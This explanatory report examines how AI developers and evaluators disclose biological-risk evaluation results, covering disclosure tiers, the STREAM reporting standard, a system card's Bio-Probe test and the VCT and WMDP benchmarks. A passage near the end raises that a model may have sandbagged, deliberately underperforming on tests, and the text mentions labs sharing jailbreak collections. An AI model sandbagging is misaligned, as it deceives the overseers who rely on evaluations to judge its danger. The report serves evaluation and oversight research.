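If a developer publishes more after good news, readers can also learn something from a short report. Suppose one evaluation in five has an alarming result. The developer shortens its public report after 90% of alarming results and, because of deadlines or commercial secrecy, after 10% of reassuring ones. Out of 100 evaluations, it would shorten 18 reports after alarming results and 8 after reassuring ones. A reader who saw a short report could then be 69% confident (18 out of 26) that the result was alarming.

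If the developer also shortened half of its reassuring reports, that figure would fall to 31% (18 out of 58). Routine vagueness would make it harder for attackers to guess which results were alarming, but also harder for everyone else.

This matters little for the overall finding, because the Forum wants developers to publish the risk level anyway. It matters more for detailed results. If a company usually publishes scores for six branches of biology and one year publishes five, an attacker may guess that the missing branch is the one to try. The company could avoid this by choosing what to publish before it sees the results, but it would then have to leave out sensitive breakdowns every time, even when they would help support an inability claim.

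### Elicitation methods and vulnerable models

The experts disagreed most openly about elicitation, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "model enhancements". These include fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and work through a task in steps). Readers need details of these enhancements to judge a low score, but the same details could help an attacker.

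The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these methods to be public, but it put them in the second tier because there was not enough agreement to put them in the first. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent or the general approach, such as giving the model tools. By contrast, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for model reports, asks developers to describe their elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail".

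Reporting the number of hours testers spent is a useful minimum, but it does not show whether they spent them well. A fuller description of their techniques seems most justified when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous skill. Techniques that failed to bring out the skill are of less immediate use to an attacker, although they might work on a later model.

The Forum advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, and says researchers should not publish the name of a model with an exploitable flaw that could greatly increase biological risk. But it also favors naming a model that is already available to the public, because outside security experts could then help fix the problem. Both recommendations apply to a public model with such a flaw, and the Forum does not explain which recommendation takes priority.

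The advice also suits academic comparisons better than company reports. An academic who compares ten models can call the weakest one "Model F", but a company can't conceal which model it means in a report about its own product, so it would have to leave out the finding. In both cases, customers would not know which model to avoid, and the developer would face less pressure to improve it. SecureBio's BioTIER, by contrast, tracks named models in public.

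### Canada's case for openness by default

The Canadian AI Safety Institute starts from the opposite assumption, recommending that evaluators "maximize transparency" by default and then decide what they need to withhold. It made the recommendation in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), written for a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI, the network's British member, describes the post as "a case for maximum transparency" in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

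The Canadian institute asks every evaluator to publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also wants almost all evaluations to include confidence intervals. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87 might be no better.

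Like the Forum, the institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the results without much risk of misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can see more sensitive material. Developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

The institute also lists three things to withhold:

- datasets that contain dangerous information
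- findings from adversarial tests that would help someone misuse a model
- test questions that could leak into training data

For each of these, it suggests an alternative to staying silent. Evaluators can explain how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, and perhaps print invented examples. They can send a method of getting past safeguards to the developer or a government institute and publish only a general description of the test. To limit contamination, they can release some questions and hold back a large share. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones may have seen the published ones in training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from 2024, also recommends publishing only some of the questions.

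Under both approaches, an evaluator would publish an overall score and withhold a dangerous question with its answer. The approaches differ when nobody is sure whether an item is hazardous. Under the Forum's approach, uncertainty is a reason to withhold the item, while under the Canadian approach the evaluator needs a reason not to publish it. Outsiders need elicitation methods, model settings and grading instructions to check a result, but it is often unclear whether these are hazardous, so the choice of approach can determine whether they are published.

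ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which is not among the Forum's 18 items. The Forum's examples of trusted bodies include rival AI companies, but ISED's do not. ISED says disclosure should be "proportionate to the potential impact and risk profile" of a system, which seems to mean that riskier systems call for fuller reports, whereas under the Forum's scheme the public may get less information as the risk increases.

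The contrast is partly due to scope, because the Canadian institute was writing about AI evaluations in general, most of which involve nothing as dangerous as a pathogen. Its members also have interests of their own, since the post recommends the network's government institutes as suitable places to hold hidden test questions.

### Companies writing their own rules

The Forum's tiers are open to objection because companies wrote them to govern their own disclosures. The developer decides whether a result is alarming enough to withhold, and no outsider has to agree. Some of the restrictions, including those on training data and on benchmarks that companies built themselves, also protect commercial interests.

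The Forum's handling of disagreement also favoured secrecy. Many experts wanted elicitation methods to be public, but those methods stayed in the second tier because there was no consensus. James Diggans had a similar complaint about the most cautious reviewers of the toxin study, though a company might also have commercial reasons for being cautious.

The Frontier Model Forum justifies the tiers by citing the danger of the information, and says it will adapt them as research and models advance. Involving the companies also makes practical sense, because their staff know the unpublished tests and have seen the results. Outsiders would have struggled to write detailed guidance without them. The tiers are only recommendations, so a government can still demand more disclosure.

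Ten days after the brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* introduced a private channel, open only to member companies, for information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also argues that limiting the range of subjects keeps the information useful. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

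These are good reasons for a private channel between engineers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had used the channel to exchange collections of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum planned to try sharing with other developers next. By May it was also exploring what it could share with governments.

But a channel between six companies does not provide independent oversight, because each of them benefits if the others accept a low standard of disclosure. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a commenter on the website GreaterWrong welcomed the idea of private channels but could not tell how the Forum would enforce the agreement, since the full text is not public.

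The tiers would be easier to trust if developers had to say what they had left out. The Forum does not ask for this, so a reader who finds no sample task in a report cannot tell whether the developer judged it dangerous or simply left it out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a 2025 comparison of model reports, found that examples of test material were poorly reported in all of them, even though the Forum puts sample tasks in its public tier. A developer could print the list of 18 items and mark each one as published, shared or private, with a reason. If it settled the list before testing began, an attacker would learn little from the omissions.

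## STREAM and what developers' model reports leave out

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), which sets out 28 criteria for describing a chemical or biological test. The criteria help readers spot what a developer should have included in a model report but left out. STREAM also gives developers a way to account for details that are too dangerous to publish.

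STREAM came from outside AI companies, unlike the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. Its eight authors include researchers at SecureBio, Stanford, the think tank GovAI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and revised the standard in response. SecureBio and METR might gain from the standard because they could be hired for the outside reviews it calls for.

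### What a STREAM score measures

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could test its model with ten biology questions that most schoolchildren could answer, and get full marks for describing the questions, the scoring and the model version in full. Readers of that report would see at once that the test was too easy to reveal much. A one-sentence report of a rigorous test would get almost no marks. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

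The first version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. It focuses on benchmarks because they are common in model reports, and on chemistry and biology because experts seem to agree more about danger thresholds there than in most other fields. Many of the criteria would also suit uplift studies and red teaming, but those would need additional criteria. For instance, a report on an uplift study should also explain how the researchers stopped the comparison group from using a chatbot at home.

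All the information has to be in one document. Even if a benchmark's designers published human experts' scores in a journal, a developer that uses the benchmark must repeat those scores in its own report.

### Six groups of criteria and the mistakes they prevent

STREAM grew out of a 2024 checklist by Luca Righetti of GovAI, one of STREAM's authors. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Righetti criticised developers for often giving a model's score without saying how human experts did on the same test. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues objected that some reports gave results only for models with their safeguards on. Both criticisms concern reports published before STREAM, so they are not evidence of what developers leave out in late 2026.

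| Group | Number of criteria | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Treating any good biology score as evidence about weapons |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Trusting a score that rests on a faulty answer key or poor grading |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Mistaking a weak test or an active filter for a weak model |
| Model performance | 3 | Mistaking chance for a real difference, or seeing only the most flattering result |
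| Baseline performance | 5 | Reading a score with nothing to compare it with |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Changing the standard after seeing the results |

To show that a test is relevant, a developer has to say who might misuse the model, what kind of weapon they might make and which of the model's abilities would help them. It should also say which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before the test. STREAM gives a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. If the model scored lower, that would be strong evidence that it lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill.

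The criteria for construction and grading cover the number of questions, the form of the answers, and the people or software that marked them. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published test of laboratory protocols with open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. This may have improved the test, but readers who didn't know about the change could have wrongly compared the result with scores on the original. Researchers have also found that some automated graders give higher marks to models from their own family.

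Bowen and colleagues' criticism is relevant to elicitation. Under STREAM, the developer should report which version it tested, which safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried to get around them. Ideally, the developer would test the model both with and without safeguards. Removing safeguards does not always raise the score. In OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher on two of the chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals also damaged the model's abilities.

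For performance, STREAM recommends reporting the average score, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It often recommends including the best score too, because one dangerous answer may matter more than a harmless average. It also recommends reporting results under other test conditions. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but reaches 63.7% with extra software, more computing time and the best of five attempts. A developer that published only the lower number would be accurate but would mislead readers about what a determined user could do.

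A human baseline can mislead. A score above the human average means little if the humans had never studied the subject. If the developer recruits experts but gives them too little time or reason to try, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. A developer without human scores can compare its model with other models, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each new model may look only slightly better than the last, even as the series passes a dangerous level.

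Under STREAM's criteria for interpretation, a developer should report what it concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how it expects the model's abilities to develop, how long its staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed. Reporting this would address thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's CB-2 decision. STREAM includes the criterion on time because, according to press reports from 2024 and 2025, some safety teams had only hours or days to consider results before a release.

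### How the scoring works

A grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. To earn half a point, a report must include every detail on a short list of minimum requirements. To earn a full point, it must also include all or most of the details on a longer list. For example, a report that gives a 95% confidence interval but not the number of runs gets half a point for uncertainty, while one that gives the number of runs but no interval gets nothing.

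Graders mark each evaluation separately, although they can mark the criteria for interpretation once for the whole report. Some criteria apply only to tests with human graders and others only to tests with an automated grader, and some tests have neither. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20 of the 28 criteria.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. This standard is strict, but an average score could hide a serious gap. A report might get 19 points out of 20 and still not identify which model the developer tested.

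Five people tested a near-final draft of STREAM by grading two recent model reports, and the authors then clarified the wording. The paper's chart of a graded report is a made-up example, so it does not rank real companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, the 2025 comparison, found poor examples of test material in every report it covered, so real reports fell short on at least one of the details that STREAM asks for.

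### What an attestation can establish

Under STREAM, a developer can leave a dangerous detail out of its report without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's attestation in the report.

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues identify several kinds of detail that a developer may need to withhold. It can black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how hard the question is. It can leave out methods of defeating safeguards if it has shared them with at least one outside party. If only sensitive details would prove that the elicitation was thorough, an outsider should vouch for it. The developer can also leave sensitive points out of its account of internal disagreements. STREAM gives developers broad discretion to use attestations for any other detail if they reasonably believe that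 publishing it would be against the public interest.

Sharing a detail with an institute gives readers less assurance than an attestation does, because the institute may never open the file and readers would not find out. An attestation records the reviewer's conclusion under their name.

How much an attestation proves depends on what the reviewer did. If the reviewer only saw the prompts, the attestation shows that the prompts exist. It is much better evidence that the test brought out what the model could do if the reviewer spent two weeks trying to improve the prompts and could not raise the score. STREAM does not specify in detail what an attestation must contain. A useful one would include the reviewer's name, the exact model version, who paid for the review, how long it took, and anything the reviewer asked for but did not get.

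Even with a good attestation, the public has to trust the reviewer. Other scientists cannot repeat the work or find a mistake the reviewer missed. The reviewer also cannot vouch for tests the developer never mentioned, or for a version of the model released later.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, published in November 2026, contains a similar passage. According to the part Turner quotes, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of Astra without safeguards would reveal sensitive, non-public information about biological threats. The experts worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI said that publishing specific findings could be dangerous because it might draw attention to harmful ideas. It printed only the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness" in coming up with new threats.

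Readers learn more from the verdict than they would if OpenAI had disclosed nothing, and OpenAI gave a specific reason for withholding the rest. However, the experts were reporting on their own test, while a STREAM attestation comes from someone who has checked the developer's work. OpenAI also chose which sentences to quote from the experts' internal report.

OpenAI asked the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an early-stage attacker without specialist knowledge. A poor result from such prompts does not rule out a better one for an expert who tried hard to get the most out of the model. Readers could judge the verdict better if they knew how many hours the experts spent and how many prompts they tried, and publishing these numbers would not help an attacker.

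### Marking Bio-Probe

The GPT-6.2 card devotes about 16 pages to the biological capabilities behind both models' High rating.

One of the tests in the card, Bio-Probe, uses the 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure whether a model can predict an experiment's outcome. In each trial, the model gets background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test.

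The table below applies STREAM to OpenAI's short description of Bio-Probe, as quoted by Turner. "Open" means that the description lacks at least one of the minimum details. These details may appear elsewhere in the card, such as in a table of results or a general methods section, so the whole card has to be checked before an open item can be scored as zero.

| Criterion | What the description gives | Mark | Would the missing detail be hazardous? |
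|---|---|---|---|
| Ability and threat | The ability, but no attacker or type of weapon | Open | Not in outline, though a full attack scenario could be |
| Meaning of a high or low score | The word "exploratory" | Open | No |
| Sample question and answer | None | Open | Possibly, but OpenAI could black out parts |
| Number of questions | 21 experimental results | Full | Nothing missing |
| Answer format and scoring | A probability, but no scoring rule | Half | No |
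| Source and checking of answers | Seven academics, but not their fields or any checks | Open | No |
| Human or automated graders | Probably none needed | Does not apply | Nothing missing |
| Exact model version | None | Open | No |
| Safeguards during the test | None | Open | No, though methods of defeating them could be |
| Elicitation | Background and a hypothesis in each trial | Open | Some techniques could be |
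| Scores | None | Open | Rarely, for an overall score |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | None | Open | No |
| Results under other conditions | None | Open | No, if the conditions are general |
| Human or other baseline | None | Open | No |
| Interpretation (five criteria) | None | Open | Mostly no |

Some of these marks are debatable. The 21 results earn a full mark only if OpenAI used each one to test a single hypothesis. If it tested several against each result, readers would also need the number of hypotheses. The word "exploratory" suggests that Bio-Probe counted for little in the High rating. STREAM accepts a plain statement to that effect instead of a threshold, so one more sentence from OpenAI would settle the point.

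The sample question is the hardest to supply. Printing one of 21 results would use up almost 5% of the test, because later models might be trained on it. It would also reveal an academic's unpublished work. OpenAI could avoid both problems by inventing a similar question, or by printing a real one after the academic had published the result.

### Why the harmless details matter

Most of the open marks in the table are for details that would not help an attacker, but some could change what a Bio-Probe score means.

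The scoring rule is one of these, and a developer that chose it after seeing the results could choose which model came out ahead. Suppose Model A gives the correct outcome a probability of 60% in all 21 cases. Model B gives the correct outcome 95% in 19 cases and the wrong outcome 95% in the other two. If OpenAI counts how often a model favours the correct outcome, A wins by 100% to 90%. If it uses the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared errors of forecasts, B wins by 0.09 to 0.16 (lower is better).

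With only 21 results in the test, a model's score is uncertain. If a model favoured the correct outcome in 15 cases, it would score 71%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 50% to 86%, making the result barely distinguishable from coin tossing. The true uncertainty may be greater, because each academic supplied three results on average, and results from one laboratory may resemble each other. OpenAI could run the model many times to average out the randomness in its answers, but this would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 21 results.

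A model with no insight could also score 71% by always predicting success, if the experiments supported 15 of the 21 hypotheses. Readers therefore need to know how many hypotheses the experiments supported. They would also want to know how biologists scored when given the same background information, because 71% would be more impressive if the biologists scored 55% than if they scored 85%.

The exact version matters in this card because OpenAI changed the models during testing. Infobae reported that early versions resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra did, and that OpenAI then adjusted what they would refuse. A refusal rate from before that change would not describe the released models. Publishing the name and date of the tested version would let readers see which results still applied, without giving anyone access to it.

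EUREKA-Bench, another test in the card, requires a model to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy separately from its novelty. Software can check accuracy against known results, but novelty is a matter of judgement, so STREAM would have the card report who or what graded it and how well the graders agreed.

OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on Sequitur's simulated laboratory test. That statement does not meet STREAM's request for a threshold, but it keeps readers from assuming that the model passed or failed.

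### Connecting the results to the rating

Readers also need to see how OpenAI got from its tests to the High rating. In thezvi's reading of the card, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High capability and slightly higher overall on those for Critical. SecureBio's separate test also found both gains and losses, in contrast to Sequitur's large improvements.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gave customers a more confident account, calling Astra the best model in the world for scientists. It cited a record score on an index that tests how well models interpret real biological data and work out how a simulated system behaves. Both accounts may be right, because the tests measure different skills. But a gain that helps scientists could also help an attacker, so the card should explain whether the gain affected the rating, and why.

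STREAM asks developers to report major uncertainties and disagreements. OpenAI included the Sequitur result, which let readers see evidence that did not match its own. To fully meet the criterion, OpenAI would also have to say how it weighed the two pieces of evidence.

If thezvi is right that the model held back in some tests, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) may explain the mismatch. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging as a subject for research, but none of STREAM's 28 criteria covers whether the model seemed to recognise the test. A careful developer could include this among the uncertainties. As models get better at recognising tests, it probably deserves its own criterion.

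### Time pressure, secrecy and gaming

McCaslin and colleagues accept that companies write model reports quickly and on commercial schedules, which may leave little time for more paperwork before a release. They asked companies for feedback, provided a three-page template, and found when they wrote their own examples that a few sentences were often enough. For a test like Bio-Probe, OpenAI would already have most of the missing details, because it had to choose a model version to run the test and a scoring rule to calculate a score. Recruiting experts for a human baseline takes more time and money, but STREAM lets a developer explain why it has no baseline and offer another comparison.

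A developer can also add details after the release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and recorded the change in a dated log at the top of the card. This is much better than leaving the gap or changing the text without notice, but people who decided whether to use the model before then had only the earlier version.

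STREAM and the companies agree in principle that developers should publish key information about their evaluations but may withhold sensitive details. Anthropic has promised to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". OpenAI has said that it will publish the scope of its tests and the reasoning behind its decisions to release models. STREAM already makes allowances for secrecy, since it changed or dropped criteria that its advisers considered too sensitive. A company that still withholds the number of runs or the size of an expert baseline should have to explain what harm publishing those numbers could do.

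Gaming is harder to prevent. STREAM's questions are meant to be too specific for a developer to satisfy with vague statements. For example, STREAM asks about the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key, not just how the developer made the test. But some criteria apply only "where applicable", and STREAM acknowledges that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has wrongly skipped one. A developer could also avoid giving a threshold for an awkward test by calling the test unimportant.

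A developer might raise its score most easily by leaving a poorly documented test out of its report. Graders mark only the evaluations they can see, so the developer would lose few points, if any. It could also omit a test with an alarming result. An attestation would help if it covered every test the developer ran, including unpublished ones. The reviewer could then confirm that the published results were a fair selection without revealing what the other tests contained.

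## The Virology Capabilities Test, a private benchmark with public scores

STREAM asks developers to describe their benchmarks in detail but does not ask them to publish every question, so readers often have to interpret scores on tests they cannot see. The best-known example in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, introduced in April 2025. SecureBio publishes the scores and keeps the questions private.

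Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three most common benchmarks in the field. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its own year, that all the frontier developers have cited SecureBio's tests in model reports or risk frameworks.

### How virologists wrote and checked the questions

The VCT tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions miss much of the tacit knowledge this work depends on. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher said the group aims each test at one specific capability and combines several tests to cover a route to harm. A VCT score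 therefore measures one kind of help an attacker might want.

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate research and an average of almost six. Together, 68 of them submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* credits 57 virologists, so the two partners may have counted contributors differently.) Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. The team then dropped any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

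The questions focus on virology methods with dual-use potential. SecureBio excluded general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

To create a baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions in the areas where they felt most competent. According to Epoch AI, the virologists could use the internet. They averaged only 22.1%.

The marking may partly explain this low score. SecureBio's multiple-choice tests require a model to select every correct answer, so a mostly right answer can count as wrong. If each question listed five statements, and a virologist judged each one correctly 75% of the time with independent errors, the virologist would get all five right on about 24% of the questions (0.75^5). A model that judged 90% of the statements correctly would score about 59%, so a large gap in scores can come from a smaller gap in knowledge.

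OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the first models tested, at 43.8%, and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to their specialties. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. SecureBio also found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already outscored the median expert.

In December 2026, SecureBio published a chart that put the expert baseline at 21.6% instead of 22.1%, with no explanation in the caption. It may have corrected some answers, dropped some questions or added experts. The half-point difference hardly matters when the newest model scores about 61%, but readers would need the questions and the experts' responses to work out what changed.

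### Why SecureBio might keep the questions private

SecureBio's announcement of the test gives no reason for withholding the questions, but preventing contamination is probably an important reason. The team removed questions that a web search could answer, and publishing the rest with their answers would make them searchable too.

The hazard is harder to judge. SecureBio says the test covers methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research, so a single question probably wouldn't help an attacker much. But 322 solved laboratory problems, chosen because they are important and hard to look up, could help someone who has no experienced colleague to ask.

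SecureBio also has a financial interest in keeping the test private. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses its tests to several developers, which might pay less for a test that anyone could download.

AI developers, the companies best placed to train on the test's questions, can see at least some of them. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks VCT scores, quotes Anthropic's statement that the test is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

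### What readers can check without the questions

Epoch AI argues that benchmarks are the only biorisk evaluations whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, because they usually come with example questions. A sample question lets a biologist judge how difficult the task is and whether it resembles real work. The sample is weaker evidence about the other 321 questions, because the test's developers chose which one to publish.

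Readers can also look at how SecureBio validated the test. Its figures show that it discarded more than a third of the submitted questions, which suggests that the review was demanding. The experts' low score is harder to interpret, because the questions may be very difficult or some of the official answers may be wrong.

SecureBio favours the first explanation. Each official answer records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio thinks leading models identify that consensus better than individual experts do. But it also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered those questions correctly would lose about 5 percentage points. Readers can't see the questions, so they can't tell how often the answer key is wrong.

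Repeat runs show whether a score was a fluke of one run. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it ran the VCT at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3. As with Bio-Probe, repeat runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the number of questions. For a test with 322 questions, that uncertainty is up to about 5.5 points either way.

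Comparisons with individual experts can be less certain, because each expert may answer only a few questions. On SecureBio's test of very rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert but one, who had answered two questions in their own field.

Readers have to trust SecureBio for everything else, because they cannot check that the answers are right, that the questions cover the methods SecureBio describes, or that no questions have leaked. Another organisation with access to the test could check much of this and publish an attestation. Developers that run the test provide a weaker check, since they would probably object if SecureBio published a much lower score for their model than they had measured.

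### WMDP and its published stand-ins

A year before the VCT, whose questions are private, researchers from several organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark with its questions and answers (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). One version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, including 1,520 on biology and others on chemistry and cybersecurity.

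They argued that private tests hold back research on preventing misuse. In particular, they wanted to help researchers develop unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove its knowledge of a chosen subject. Researchers can compare unlearning methods much more easily if they can all run the same test on their own computers.

To make publication safer, the team wrote stand-ins for the most hazardous questions. Each stand-in covers knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms one part of it. Experts removed questions they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. The team also took legal advice on US export controls. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

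Stand-in questions are useful only if models that can answer them tend to be able to answer hazardous questions too. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored similarly on these private questions and the public ones, both before and after unlearning. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut Yi-34B's score from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

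This is encouraging, but it covers only two early models, and with 122 questions the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

Stand-ins can also mislead in ways this experiment would miss. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out that models may learn about notorious pathogens from different kinds of text than they do about ordinary microbes. There may be less public information about laboratory work with a notorious pathogen, but more about its history as a weapon. A model's score on an ordinary microbe could therefore be too high or too low to represent its knowledge of the dangerous one. Their benchmark has 1,010 open-ended prompts that can name real pathogens, and they reduce the hazard by not supplying answers. But software can't mark the responses automatically, and they needed 15 experts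 to assess those from one model.

Because WMDP is public, its questions may also have ended up in training data, so a high score in 2026 might reflect memorization. The 122 private questions offer a partial check, because the first models tested did about equally well on the public and private sets. If a newer model does better on the public set, contamination could be the reason, but the gap could also appear if the developer had removed only the most hazardous material from the training data.

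The VCT's questions come from problems that virologists encountered in the laboratory, which makes it more realistic than a test of short factual questions. Keeping the questions private should also protect the test for longer. But the VCT is partly a stand-in too, because it leaves out the most hazardous methods. A student with a new idea for unlearning would also need permission to use it, whereas they could download WMDP and start work.

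### How SecureBio protects its tests

Private questions can still leak, especially when several companies have copies. SecureBio describes five protections in its published principles for testing models.

| Protection | How it helps | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout set: some questions that SecureBio shares with no outside organisation | Gives a clean score to compare with the score on shared questions | A small set can miss a small leak |
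| Marker strings in the test files | Help people find leaked copies | Fail if someone copies a question without the marker |
| No answers or scoring details for developers | A developer that kept the questions would have to work out the answers | Developers cannot point out mistakes in the answer key |
| Summary scores only | Developers cannot see which questions to train on | Neither developers nor readers can see the pattern of mistakes |
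| A ban on training with the test | Gives SecureBio grounds for complaint if a developer breaks it | Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation |

A marker string, or canary string, is a sequence of characters so unusual that it should appear only in the files it marks. Testers can search the internet for it, and developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. If a model can complete the string from memory, its training data probably included a marked file.

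The rule about answers applies to private tests that SecureBio runs for developers. A developer that runs a licensed copy itself would presumably need a way to grade the results, so the ban on training matters more in that case.

The holdout set provides the most direct evidence of contamination. For example, a tester with 320 questions might share 240 with developers, hold back 80 chosen at random, and give all 320 to an older model and a new one.

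| Model | Correct on 240 shared questions | Correct on 80 held-out questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 108 (45%) | 36 (45%) | 0 points |
| New model | 168 (70%) | 40 (50%) | 20 points |

The older model's results suggest that the two sets are equally hard. The new model's gap between the sets exceeds the 95% margin of about 12 points either way, so it is too large to attribute to chance. The gap probably arose because some of the shared questions were in that model's training data.

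The tester can also estimate how many of the shared questions leaked. If the new model remembers every leaked answer and gets half of the other questions right, it must have seen about 96 of the shared questions. It would get those 96 right, plus half of the remaining 144, for a total of 168. A fair report would use the held-out score of 50%, not the 70% on the shared questions.

A smaller leak would be much harder to detect. If only 24 questions had leaked, the model would score about 55% on the shared set, and a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. The comparison would also fail if both sets leaked, because both scores would rise. This is a concern for proprietary models, since testers often have to send their questions to the developer's servers. If testers published the shared and held-out scores side by side, readers could look for contamination without seeing the questions.

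### Scores to late 2026 and the shortcut-resistant version

The best VCT scores have risen steadily since the test came out.

| Model | Release or test date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (pre-release version) | November 2026 | About 61% |

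The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeOverBench and the rest from SecureBio. Differences of a few points may reflect test settings. For example, SecureBio's score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a test without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent. But settings are unlikely to explain a rise of 17 points in 19 months.

Some of that rise could have come from shortcuts, which are clues that let a model find the right answer without understanding the problem. In a badly written multiple-choice test, for example, the correct options might be longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones. A tester can check for this by showing the model only the options, without the question. If it still does much better than chance, the options contain clues to the answers. For questions with images, the tester can remove the image and see whether the score falls.

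SecureBio has since introduced VCT-v2, which it describes as "more shortcut-resistant". SecureBio does not say in its summary of the GPT-6.2 Astra tests which shortcuts it found or how it removed them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra on each. If the two versions are otherwise equally hard, shortcuts did little to raise either model's score on the original. Readers can't confirm that they are, and easier questions in VCT-v2 could have offset the loss of the shortcuts.

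### What another high score adds

GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who took the VCT, and SecureBio reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. Beating the experts therefore no longer sets a new model apart from its rivals. Scores can still rise, since GPT-6.2 Astra misses almost two in five questions, but some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key. SecureBio has acknowledged that expert knowledge may stop being a reliable standard.

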